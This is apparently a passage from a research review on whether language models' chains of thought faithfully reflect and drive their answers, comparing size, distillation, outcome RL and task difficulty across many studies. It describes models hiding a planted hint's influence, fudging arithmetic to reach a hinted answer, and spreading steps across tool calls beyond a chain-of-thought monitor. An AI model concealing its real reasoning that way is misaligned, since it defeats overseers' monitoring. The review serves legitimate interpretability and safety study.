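Necessity also varies with the task while the model stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews, some with one telling word and others with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3% on the simple reviews to 35% on the conflicting ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. Both models crossed the 20% line between decorative and genuine steps without any change in training. (MiniMax-M2.5 scored 100% on the simple reviews. It's hard to believe that every sentence about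 a one-word clue was essential, so its 37% on real reviews may be unreliable too.)

Basu and Chakraborty also looked inside three smaller models. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, at the point where the model gives its answer, and checked how much the result changed when they shuffled the sentences of the chain. A large difference suggests that the model responds to the content of the steps as well as their position. Basu and Chakraborty emphasise the largest difference, 19 percentage points for "DeepSeek-R1" on film reviews. This model, also distilled, has 7 billion parameters. Its average difference over the five tasks was about 10 points, the same as for the similarly sized Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3-0.6B averaged about 3.

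### Why the redundancy bound fails

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection that deleting a step may change little if a model has several routes to its answer. They reply with their bound, under which a model with *k* independent routes has a necessity of at most 1/*k*. Rearranged, this becomes

$$k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}.$$

For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, necessity is 0.1%, so *k* is at most 1,000, a bound that a model with only two routes would satisfy. Basu and Chakraborty write that *k* must be at least 1,000, and they reject redundancy as an explanation for the low score because nobody needs a thousand routes to decide whether a review is positive. That premise is reasonable, but the inequality doesn't require a thousand routes, so it doesn't support rejecting redundancy.

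Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero. Suppose a model solves the pens problem like this: "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31. Or take the 5 broken pens out of one box, which leaves 7, and 7 + 12 + 12 = 31." Deleting any one step leaves one of the two calculations intact, so the answer doesn't change even if the model uses both.

A score of 0.1% is just as easy to explain. If chains are of similar length, a model could get this score by having two complete routes to the answer on 999 questions out of 1,000 and only one route, with every step essential, on the remaining one. The extra route doesn't have to be in the chain. The question stays in the prompt, so a model that can answer it directly always has a second route.

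The bound is more useful for high scores. A necessity of 91% means *k* can't be more than about 1.1, so the model must usually have had only one route. If the changed answers are real answers, a high necessity is therefore evidence that the model relies on its steps. A low necessity isn't evidence that the model doesn't use them, however.

### Disclosure in models with the same base

Chua and Evans compared better-matched models, although they measured disclosure instead of reliance. DeepSeek built both DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model, so the two have the same size and pretraining. Chua and Evans ran the hint test on both, using multiple-choice questions. When a Stanford professor's opinion had changed the answer, R1's chain described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for V3's. A judge model counted only chains that described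 the hint as affecting the answer, not those that merely repeated it.

Other comparisons showed similar gaps. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, disclosed the professor's influence 47% of the time. No ordinary model exceeded 13%, including Qwen's 72-billion-parameter chat model. When the hint was a black square beside one of the options, the three reasoning models disclosed it 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model. When a user asked "Are you sure?", disclosure was close to zero for every model.

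Reasoning models write chains two to five times as long, so they might mention more hints because they mention more of everything. Chua and Evans therefore also counted cases where a model wrote that a hint had influenced it although it hadn't switched its answer. The reasoning models still did better with these cases included.

This is good evidence that training can greatly change disclosure while size stays fixed. It is less clear whether the reward for correct answers is responsible. Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models disclose little because of their preference training, in which a reward model scores the whole response. It may give a lower score to a chain in which the model admits deferring to a professor. An automatic check of the final answer would give the same score with or without the admission.

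To test the idea, they collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which disclosed the hint. They asked GPT-4o to rate each response, as a stand-in for the private reward models that developers use. Leaving out ties, it preferred the response without the disclosure 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. The gap between R1 and V3 might therefore come partly from preference training that discourages disclosure in ordinary models, and not only from anything that outcome RL teaches. (DeepSeek also gave R1 some preference training, but apparently as a smaller part of the whole.)

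A distilled model is again a problem for the view that RL is essential. After SFT on R1's chains, with no RL of its own, Llama-70B disclosed the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original chat version hardly ever did. But it disclosed the black square only 9% of the time, against R1's 25%, and the smaller distilled models tended to disclose less. RL may have been needed to produce the habit in R1, but other models could then learn it by imitation.

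### RL-trained models against distilled ones

A fairer test of the training objective compares an RL-trained model with a distilled model of the same size. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlation or Causation*, using three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B mainly with RL, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by distillation, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model.

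In one test, they replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning. In another, they added a wrong opinion to the question, such as "I think the answer is 29". A model showed the ideal pattern on a task if the random reasoning lowered its accuracy by a statistically significant amount and the opinion did not. QwQ-32B showed this pattern on five of the six tasks, and the other two models each showed it on three.

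This is weaker support for RL than it looks, because the ideal pattern combines reliance on the chain with resistance to suggestion. On the three tasks where the distilled model fell short of that ideal, random reasoning did lower its accuracy, but so did the wrong opinion, by between 2% and 6% of the original level. QwQ-32B's one failure was on LogiQA, the set of logic questions, where neither change had a significant effect. The distilled model and the chat model depended on their written reasoning on all six tasks, and the RL-trained model did on five. RL seems to have made the model harder to sway, which is useful, but it didn't make the chain matter on more tasks.

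Fu and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter base model twice on one set of maths problems, once by distillation and once by RL. This is probably the best-controlled comparison of the two objectives. The distilled version did better on a standard maths test, but the RL version did better when the researchers added irrelevant facts to the questions, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5". They think this suggests that distillation teaches more superficial patterns. But the test never changes the chain of reasoning, so the result could equally reflect a difference in how well the models ignore distractions.

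*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning and on its memory. The researchers used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and tried to change its answers in two separate ways. One was to append a misleading sentence to the reasoning chain, for example that a reliable expert suggests B. The other was to fine-tune the model to memorise a wrong answer. In both tests, DeepSeek's distilled models switched to the wrong answer more often than models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, which Wang and colleagues class as RL-trained.

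The memory test bears more directly on genuine reasoning. After the fine-tuning, the distilled models more often wrote a chain that supported the implanted answer. Since that answer came from the fine-tuning, the chain justified an answer that the model had reached another way. Wang and colleagues also found where memory and reasoning compete in one distilled model, R1-Llama-8B. They copied the values of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from the unaltered model into the fine-tuned one. This restored the original answer 87% of the time, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads.

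The result for the misleading sentence is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a model that follows it as lacking confidence in its own reasoning. But the sentence is part of the chain, so a model that follows it is literally relying on its chain. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar behaviour and interpreted it the opposite way. They showed models their own reasoning with a wrong answer attached and asked whether they agreed. Models with higher SLRC tended to agree more often, with a correlation of 0.53 across eleven models (p = 0.09). Basu and Chakraborty regard this as a downside of actually processing the text.

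The grouping in Wang and colleagues' study is also unreliable. Alibaba trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models largely by distillation from bigger ones, and Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning with SFT alone. Part of the comparison is therefore between two sets of distilled models. Larger models also resisted both kinds of interference better.

Anand, of PES University, proposes that distillation transfers the appearance of careful reasoning without the checking, and calls this difference the "Verifier Gap". Anand inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning on GSM8K problems. The RL-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, caught the error and recovered up to 90.2% of the time. Distilled models often passed over the error and still gave the correct answer, in 47.8% of cases for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 44.8% for Llama-70B. This became more common as the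 size of the distilled models increased.

These findings partly support both explanations. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than any of its distilled students but did not pass over errors the most, which favours training over size alone as the explanation. Among the distilled models, which all learned by imitation, the larger ones ignored the written steps more, as the scale view predicts. Both findings depend on separating open recoveries from silent ones, and Jia and Mu's automatic judge gave very different figures for that distinction when its instructions changed.

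Anand also found that the larger distilled models had the correct answer among their ten most likely candidates 94.1% of the time before they began to reason, but that their accuracy fell to 33.9% without a chain. Anand interprets this as evidence that the models use the chain as extra room to compute, whatever it contains. But most answers are fairly small whole numbers, which makes it easy for the correct one to be among ten candidates. Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest otherwise for what is probably the same distilled Llama-70B. On the same set of problems, deleting a step changed its answer 93% of the time, which makes it one of their best examples of genuine reasoning.

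A distilled model's reasoning may depend as much on its teacher as on the training method. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested fifteen open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by interrupting their reasoning with distracting steps. In control experiments, distilled models inherited their teachers' weakness at recovering from such steps, even when every chain in the training data was correct. A gap between distilled and RL-trained models could therefore come from a particular teacher's habits, which would make it weak evidence about imitation in general.

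### The same model before and after RL

Testing one model before and after RL avoids most of these problems, because the size, architecture and pretraining stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained R1-Llama-8B further with GRPO, a common form of outcome RL that scores several attempts at a question against one another. Before and after this training, they planted one wrong answer in the model's chain and a different one in its memory. Before RL, the model gave the answer from the chain 38% of the time and the one from memory 38% of the time. Afterwards, both figures were 26%, so the share of cases in which it gave neither rose from 24% to 48%. Its accuracy in the subject it trained on also rose, from 73% to 87%. RL made the model less likely to answer from memory, which supports the case, but also less likely to follow its chain.

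Fu and colleagues applied GRPO to two versions of Qwen2.5-3B. In the chat version, the number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four out of six. But the model's reliance on its reasoning barely changed, as random reasoning cut its accuracy by an average of 61% before RL and 59% afterwards. The number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose because the wrong opinion no longer had a significant effect on three of them.

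The base version is better evidence for RL. Averaged over the same six tasks, the share of accuracy lost when the reasoning was random rose from 41% to 65% after 2,000 training steps. Most of the increase came from arithmetic, where the share rose from 5% to 98% on addition and from 48% to 80% on multiplication. RL may be able to teach a model to use its chain of thought if it doesn't already, but may add little if it does.

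RL can also make a chain's steps more coherent. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) applied GRPO to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found fewer errors between one step and the next on GSM8K. The paper warns that steps can follow from one another without forming a valid solution. The answer also may not depend on the chain, even when the chain is more coherent.

The broadest before-and-after test gives mixed results. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) applied outcome RL to the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut each chain after every token and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer differed from its probability given the full chain. The average difference is large if the model settles on its answer late and close to zero if it does so before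 it starts to write. This average fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of the tasks without using its chain, so they also trained it to answer directly. On the tasks where the chain had ended up with little influence on the answer, direct training improved accuracy about as much as training with the chain had.

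## The case that training for correct answers weakens reasoning

On another view, training matters more than size, but outcome RL does harm. A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the answer follows from the chain, so answers can stop following from it as training continues. This view fits the 19 tasks on which Yu and colleagues saw the chain lose influence during RL. The main evidence comes from the benchmark *RFEval*, which inserts a complete flawed argument into a model's reasoning and tests how the model responds.

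### How RFEval works

Han and colleagues assembled 7,186 problems of seven kinds: code, maths, logic, claims about scientific tables, questions about medical abstracts, legal questions, and decisions on whether to accept a research paper. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. GPT-5 checked an initial 8,499 arguments and rejected about 15%. Human reviewers approved 90% of a sample overall, but only 75% of its maths arguments and 65% of its code arguments.

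A model first solves the problem normally. It then gets the same problem with the flawed argument already at the start of its thinking, as if the model had written it, and continues from there. For both runs, o3 labels which answer the reasoning supports and which answer the model gives. Its labels matched human annotators' labels about 95% of the time.

Write *r* and *a* for the reasoning and answer in the first run, *r*<sub>new</sub> and *a′* for what the model writes after the flawed argument, and *S* for the answer that a piece of text supports. Han and colleagues call the model's reasoning faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

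- The first run is coherent, so *r* and *a* support the same answer or the text explains the change.
- The second run is coherent too, and this includes the step from the flawed argument to *r*<sub>new</sub>. A model that abandons the argument has to identify what was wrong with it.
- The flawed argument had an effect, which means that $S(r_{\text{new}}) \neq S(r)$ or $S(a') \neq S(a)$.

The score is the share of problems on which a model meets all three. Han and colleagues count only problems where the flawed argument contradicts the model's own reasoning from the first run, because otherwise they would have no reason to expect a change. They call the share of such problems coverage.

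Twelve open models failed on 49.7% of the scored problems. Most failures came from incoherence after the flawed argument. Without that argument, the models were usually coherent. Qwen3-32B, for example, was coherent 99% of the time in its first runs, but its overall score was 73%, the highest of the twelve.

Mistral's Magistral-Small had the lowest score, at 26%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 28% and 32%. Their developers trained all three with RL on reasoning problems. DeepSeek's four distilled models, which learned by imitation, scored between 56% and 64%. This looks like support for the view that RL does harm, but Alibaba also used RL to train Qwen3-32B, and the twelve models differ in many other ways. (Size didn't sort them either, since scores rose with size in the Qwen3 family and fell in gpt-oss.)

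### The same model after different training

Han and colleagues therefore compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. They used 7-billion-parameter models from two families, Xiaomi's MiMo and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The table gives each version's score, with its coverage in brackets.

| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
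| SFT only | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
| RL only | 58.7% (54%) | Not tested |
| SFT, then RL | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

SFT changed the scores little, but RL after SFT lowered them by 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. Coverage was nearly the same before and after RL, so that comparison is the fairest in the table. The Olmo base model's score is harder to compare with the others because it comes from a much smaller set of problems.

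The RL-only result fits poorly with the view that Han and colleagues' study supports. Applying RL directly to MiMo's base model lowered the score by less than one point. If rewarding correct answers were enough to separate the chain from the answer, that version's score should have dropped more. The larger drop, which may not indicate harm, appeared only when RL followed SFT.

Two model families at one size are also limited evidence, and the Olmo comparison may not isolate the effect of RL. The institute's usual recipe puts preference tuning between SFT and RL, so some of the 10-point drop may come from that stage. The missing Olmo result would help, and it could come from the versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists separate versions for maths, code, instruction-following and a general mix.

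### What a lower score means

Suppose the flawed argument for the pens problem is "3 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 5 = 41", and the model answered 31 in its first run. It could respond in several ways:

| What the model writes next | Its answer | Coherent? | Did the argument have an effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So 41 pens work." | 41 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so 31 pens work." | 31 | Yes | No | Fail |
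| "36 − 5 = 31", with no comment on the 46 | 31 | No | No | Fail |
| "So 41 pens work." | 31 | No | Yes | Fail |

The test deliberately penalises silent correction, as in the third row. That chain is incoherent to a reader because it contains two conflicting calculations and no explanation. But it may not show a failure of reliance, since the model may have detected the error and recomputed without writing that down.

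The second row is stranger because the formula contradicts one of Han and colleagues' own examples. They present an open self-correction as faithful, and most people would agree. But under their formula, a model that openly corrects the argument and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed from the first run. Their code may treat these cases differently. If it follows the formula, a model that starts with the right answer can pass mainly by being misled, so the score partly measures how easily the model is misled.

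This would explain why base models do so well. If they follow written steps more closely than other models, as Lanham and colleagues suspected, they should also be more likely to continue a flawed argument to its conclusion.

It could also explain the drop after RL. The MiMo version with SFT and RL scored lower than the RL-only version, and the main difference was that it returned to its original position more often. The flawed argument had no effect in 69% of its failures, compared with 38% for the RL-only version, which is about 37% of all scored problems against 16%. Incoherence after the flawed argument was less common in the version with SFT and RL, at about 15% of problems against 22%. Some of the 37% may be silent corrections, since a silent correction fails on both conditions and the breakdown seems to count each failure only once.

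The drop was also concentrated in two of the seven kinds of problem. On maths, the version with SFT and RL scored 7%, compared with 34% for the RL-only version. On medical abstracts, it scored 42%, compared with 70%. On the other five kinds together, the two versions were almost equal, at about 60% and 61%.

The maths result probably reflects mathematical ability. The SFT-and-RL version's own reasoning contradicted the flawed argument on 97% of maths problems, compared with 57% for the RL-only version. Since the flawed arguments all lead to wrong answers, the SFT-and-RL version was probably right much more often, and a model that can solve a problem has good reason to reject a wrong solution.

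Han and colleagues argue that ability doesn't explain their faithfulness scores. After they controlled for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. But controlling for differences between models removes any overall difference in their ability, which could matter when comparing two versions of MiMo.

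The RL studies in the previous section also suggest that RL may make models more resistant to misleading text in general. After RL, Wang and colleagues' model less often gave the wrong answer planted in its chain of thought, and Fu and colleagues' chat model was harder to sway with a wrong opinion. Such resistance would lower a model's *RFEval* score even if the model still relied on the steps it wrote itself.

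### Planted hints at four stages of Olmo 3

Testing preference tuning and RL separately suggests that the damage happens at a different stage. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Arav Dhoot ran the hint test on four versions of Olmo 3: the base model and the same model after SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and outcome RL. The hint was a wrong answer, shown with a made-up success rate in a block of metadata above the question. Dhoot used 100 exam questions that the base model could usually answer and ran each question 20 times on each version.

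When the model followed the hint after SFT, its chain of thought left out the hint's influence 43% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. The rate rose above 50% after DPO, and outcome RL did not meaningfully change it. So the model became less likely to disclose the hint's influence with preference training, as Chua and Evans's explanation for ordinary models would predict. RL did make the model less likely to follow the hint.

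The chains also read differently. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, pointed out that it conflicted with the metadata, and gave in. After DPO, it often changed a number or dropped a minus sign partway through so that the calculation arrived at the hinted answer. In the pens problem, that would be like writing "3 × 12 = 34" to reach 29. After RL, the model tended to cite the success rate instead of the planted answer itself. (A Claude model estimated how common these patterns were, so the details are rough.)

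The base model had the highest concealment rate, but this was mostly an artefact. In 85% of the cases counted as concealment, it produced very long text that often repeated the question and never discussed the metadata. In others, it gave its answer before any reasoning or wrote no reasoning. Using the base model as the baseline would therefore have made SFT look much more helpful than it was.

Dhoot also compared each version with and without a chain. Writing a chain reduced the unwanted behaviour by 11 percentage points after SFT and 13 points after RL, but made no clear difference after DPO. This suggests the RL version's chain still had some effect on its answers.

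### Chains that contradict the answer

The clearest sign of drift during RL comes from models that reason about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations, such as which side of an object faces the camera. The model received a full reward for a correct answer in the right format and a small one for the format alone. At intervals during training, a judge model checked whether the chain of thought reached the same conclusion as the final answer.

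Accuracy rose during training, while agreement between the model's reasoning and its answer generally fell. The model increasingly chose the correct option after reasoning that supported a different one. This loss of coherence occurred even on ordinary questions with no misleading text planted in them, so resistance to such text can't be the whole explanation.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding misleading and helpful captions and reasoning-chain openings to the training questions. This made the model better at ignoring false captions, but its reasoning chains and answers still became less consistent with each other. Results varied widely between runs with different random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets, so the general decline is more believable than any comparison between particular versions.

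The task may have made drift easy, because a contradictory chain doesn't lower accuracy if the answer hardly depends on the chain. Zhao and colleagues tested five open models that other teams had trained with RL from the same starting model, and made them answer without reasoning. On four of five question sets, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points for every model. On the fifth, two of the models did 5 or 6 points better without reasoning.

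When Zhao and colleagues planted the start of a wrong chain, the models that kept the highest accuracy were also the ones whose chains most often contradicted their answers. A high accuracy score could thus hide a chain that no longer explained the answer. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two of Google's Gemini models were both more accurate under this test and more coherent. Their developers use RL too, so the loss of coherence isn't an inevitable result of it. (The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues could only instruct these models to begin with the wrong reasoning, and couldn't write it directly into their chains.)

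### Disclosure can improve during RL

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) is cited in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) for the finding that models' chains often become more informative early in outcome RL, but that longer training doesn't sustain the improvement. The early improvement is evidence against the claim that outcome RL weakens every aspect of written reasoning, since disclosure should fall as training goes on if that were true.

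Xiong and colleagues then studied the pattern in two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen. They trained versions of each on different kinds of problem for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They planted hints in most of their tests. A monitor model read each chain, and its score was the share of true cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. For example, catching 80% and clearing 90% would give a score of 0.72.

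| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over both models and several test areas. The first column probably overstates the early gains somewhat, because Xiong and colleagues took the best result from the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make the best of several results look like progress. They measured later gains from that peak, which makes the levelling-off look sharper. The improvement wasn't universal, as training Qwen3-4B on science made its chains noticeably less informative on code questions.

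Both models had learned to write long chains through SFT before this RL began. The same order of training lowered scores in *RFEval*, but here disclosure mostly improved. RL after SFT can therefore make a model more likely to disclose a hint while making it less likely to accept a flawed argument.

These results don't show that models came to rely more on their chains, however. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied output and more attention to the prompt, which contains the hints. They found no similar link between the gains and stronger dependence on the chain. Models with more informative chains often attended less to the chain when writing their answers. A model could become better at mentioning a hint simply because it attends more to the prompt.

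### Imitation can weaken reasoning too

The effects of SFT depend on what the model imitates, even though SFT looks safe in *RFEval*. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on question-and-answer datasets, most of which had no reasoning steps. These models are several generations old, but the experiment is useful because it trained them on answers without using RL.

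Lobo and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step, and cut the chains short or replaced the later steps with dots. After Llama was trained on medical or common-sense questions, these edits generally changed its answers less often than before, so it relied less on its chain. Training had little effect on how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to the edits. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task, which would mean that size affects how much damage training can do.

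Llama's chains of thought also got worse. In one example, the original model worked through the details of a patient's eye problem, while the fine-tuned version repeated in step after step that the patient had pain and blurry vision. Lobo and colleagues had trained it to produce answers without steps, and nothing in that training rewarded useful steps.

Training a model to imitate good reasoning can have the opposite effect, even when outcome RL follows. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which their 3-billion-parameter model barely relied on its chain after RL, including solving small sudoku puzzles and rotating a grid of numbers. They went back to the original model, fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, and then applied the same outcome RL.

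Without the SFT stage, their measure of reliance fell during RL from about 0.1 to 0.05 (0 means the chain has no effect). It rose to between about 0.18 and 0.28 with 2 or 8 examples of good reasoning, and to about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

This is nearly the reverse of the *RFEval* result, in which RL after SFT did worst. But the two tests measure different things. Yu and colleagues cut short the model's own chain of reasoning on puzzles it struggled to solve without one. Han and colleagues inserted a wrong argument written by another model. In their test, the MiMo version with SFT and RL scored far below the RL-only version on maths, where it could probably find the right answer itself. A model may need its own steps to solve a hard puzzle and still reject another model's wrong steps on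 an easy problem.

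## The case that task difficulty relative to ability decides

That contrast between hard puzzles and easy problems suggests that a model relies on its chain of thought when it can't do the task without one. Size and training objective still matter on this view, but mainly because they affect what the model can do unaided.

A model that can solve the pens problem internally may fail to do so if the shop also has twenty deliveries and sales to add and subtract. It may then have to write down a running total, and a mistake in that total would carry through to its answer. The model's size and training are the same in both cases, and only the task has changed.

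Experimenters can measure a task's difficulty for a model by the model's accuracy without a chain. They can do this before they edit anything, so the view isn't circular, as it would be if "difficult" just meant that the model relied on its chain. If the view is right, a model should rely on its chain more for tasks on which its no-chain accuracy is lower. Two models with the same no-chain accuracy on a task should rely on their chains about equally, even if one is much larger or was trained differently. And if training teaches a model to do a task internally, the model should rely less on written steps for that task.

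Some earlier results fit the prediction that a single model relies more on its reasoning steps when a task is harder for it. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied less on their chains of thought for easier sums, and Basu and Chakraborty found that Claude Opus's necessity score rose when film reviews contained conflicting signals.

### Why some problems need written steps

A transformer with 40 layers can do at most 40 rounds of computation before it writes a token. Each round can work on many things in parallel, so a wide network can handle a problem that splits into independent parts. Width helps much less when every step depends on the previous step's result, as when someone shuffles cups and asks where the ball has gone. The model can get around the 40-round limit by writing down where the ball is after each move.

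This is the basis of the necessity argument, which Xin credits to Emmons and colleagues (2025). Regardless of what training rewarded, if a model has to write out intermediate results to reach its answer, changing them should change the answer, and a monitor has a chance to read them.

No-chain accuracy also sets a minimum for how often the chain matters. With *p* and *q* again for accuracy without and with a chain, the chain must have changed the answer on every question that the model gets right only with it, and there are at least *q* − *p* of these. The earlier limit on matching answers sets a maximum, so

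$$q - p \;\le\; \text{share of answers that the chain changes} \;\le\; 2 - p - q.$$

For a model that always succeeds with its chain, *q* is 1 and both limits equal 1 − *p*. The chain then changes exactly the answers that the model would otherwise get wrong. (This says nothing about which words in the chain did the work, so edits to the text are still necessary.)

The argument explains why a model would rely on its written reasoning when a task requires it, but not why the model would stop relying on it on easier tasks. It also covers only the results that the model needs to write down. A model can follow a planted hint without a long calculation, so it can rely on its written arithmetic and still not mention the hint.

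A model can also write intermediate results outside its chain of thought. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some successful simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no chain of thought, only tool calls, which are instructions to other software. A model reads its earlier tool calls and their results on the next pass, as it would read a chain of thought, so it can spread a long series of steps across them.

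### Tracking four boxes

Xin designed a task in which every correct intermediate step is known in advance. Four numbered boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps. It writes the full arrangement after each swap, following the format of three worked examples, and then gives the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

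To test reliance, Xin gives the model the start of a solution, replaces the last arrangement in it with a different valid one, and lets the model continue. Here is a problem with four swaps and an edit at step 2:

| Step | Correct chain | Edited chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1: swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2: swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **C B A D** |
| 3: swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | C B D A |
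| 4: swap boxes 1 and 3 | D C B A | D B C A |

A model that works from the edited line ends on D B C A, and one that returns to the correct path ends on D C B A. Any other answer means the model made a mistake of its own. Most tests on ordinary maths problems can't separate these outcomes as clearly.

Xin tested 25 models. Ten are Qwen3 models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, with a base and a post-trained version of each. Three are from Google's Gemma 3 family and three from Meta's Llama 3. Eight are versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, most of them saved partway through pretraining, and the last is a compressed copy of a Qwen3 model. Every model attempted 1,800 problems in each condition.

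The Qwen3 results are the most useful because the base and post-trained models come in matching sizes. Each cell lists the base model's result first. Step accuracy is the share of the model's own chains that were correct up to the point where the edit would come.

| Parameters | Step accuracy | Two swaps, no written steps | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22% / 23% | 2% / 9% | 16% / 18% |
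| 1.7 billion | 53% / 93% | 31% / 23% | 38% / 85% |
| 4 billion | 97% / 96% | 37% / 46% | 93% / 91% |
| 8 billion | 98% / 89% | 34% / 45% | 93% / 94% |
| 14 billion | 99.8% / 99.9% | 51% / 58% | 97% / 99.6% |

Without written steps, no capable model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. Accuracy without steps averaged 4.1% across the twelve models from the three main families whose step accuracy was at least 50%. With written steps, the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 99.7% of the problems with 24 swaps. By the formula above, those steps changed about 96% of its answers on problems with at least four swaps.

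Reliance, measured as the share of edits that a model followed, rose with size in all three families. Gemma 3 went from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 85% at 4 billion and 98% at 12 billion, and Llama 3 from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion. Xin fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(N) = \ell + (1-\ell)\,\sigma\big(a(\log_{10} N - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*R* is the share of edits followed, and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens to and from numbers. ℓ is the floor, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and 10<sup>*b*</sup> is the size at which reliance is halfway from the floor to 100%. For Qwen3, the fitted floor was zero and the halfway point was 1.07 billion parameters, with an R² of 0.89.

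Step accuracy predicted reliance better than size did, with a correlation of 0.99 across all 25 models. Post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B had step accuracies of 93% and 94%, and both followed 85% of the edits. Llama 3.1 8B is larger than either, but it had a step accuracy of 85% and followed only 73% of the edits. Xin therefore proposes predicting capability on the task from size, and then reliance from capability.

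Post-training made little difference once a model was capable. When Xin counted only problems on which the model's own chain was correct up to the edit, the base and post-trained models differed by less than 3 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and above. At 1.7 billion they differed by 28 points, but at that size the post-trained model was also much better at the task.

### Following an edit takes ability too

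The test counts a model as not following an edit if it accepts the edited line but gets a later swap wrong. The smallest models' low scores may therefore reflect poor tracking of the swaps more than a tendency to ignore the text.

Xin's breakdown of the outcomes suggests the same. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model followed the edit in 16% of runs and returned to the correct path in 4%, while most of the remaining runs ended in some other mistake. Counting only the runs that either followed the edit or returned to the correct path, 80% followed the edit, compared with about 98% or more for models with at least 4 billion parameters. That difference is far smaller than a rise from 16% to 97%.

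The correlation of 0.99 has the same weakness, since a model must apply swaps correctly both to get its own steps right and to follow an edit. Bentham and colleagues' objection applies here in reverse, because a more able model looks more reliant on its steps when it can work out what follows from the edit.

Xin anticipates this objection and again counts only the problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. Reliance still rose with size among the twelve capable models (rank correlation 0.80), and Xin concludes that size matters even when correctness is held fixed. But this control covers only the steps before the edit. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model followed 58% of edits on these problems, while its own chains solved only 3% of the problems with 24 swaps. It must often make mistakes later in a chain, so limited ability could still explain the 58%.

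No model returned to the correct path more than 6% of the time, which is firmer evidence. The models can therefore rarely have been computing the right answer internally and ignoring their written steps.

The finding about post-training is narrow. At 4 billion parameters and above, the base and post-trained models followed between 91% and 99.6% of edits, which left little room for training to raise reliance. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain before its response. And according to the Qwen3 technical report, Alibaba made the post-trained models of all five sizes mainly by distilling larger ones and reserved its full course of RL on reasoning problems for bigger models. Xin therefore compared base models with distilled ones, which doesn't isolate the effect of outcome RL.

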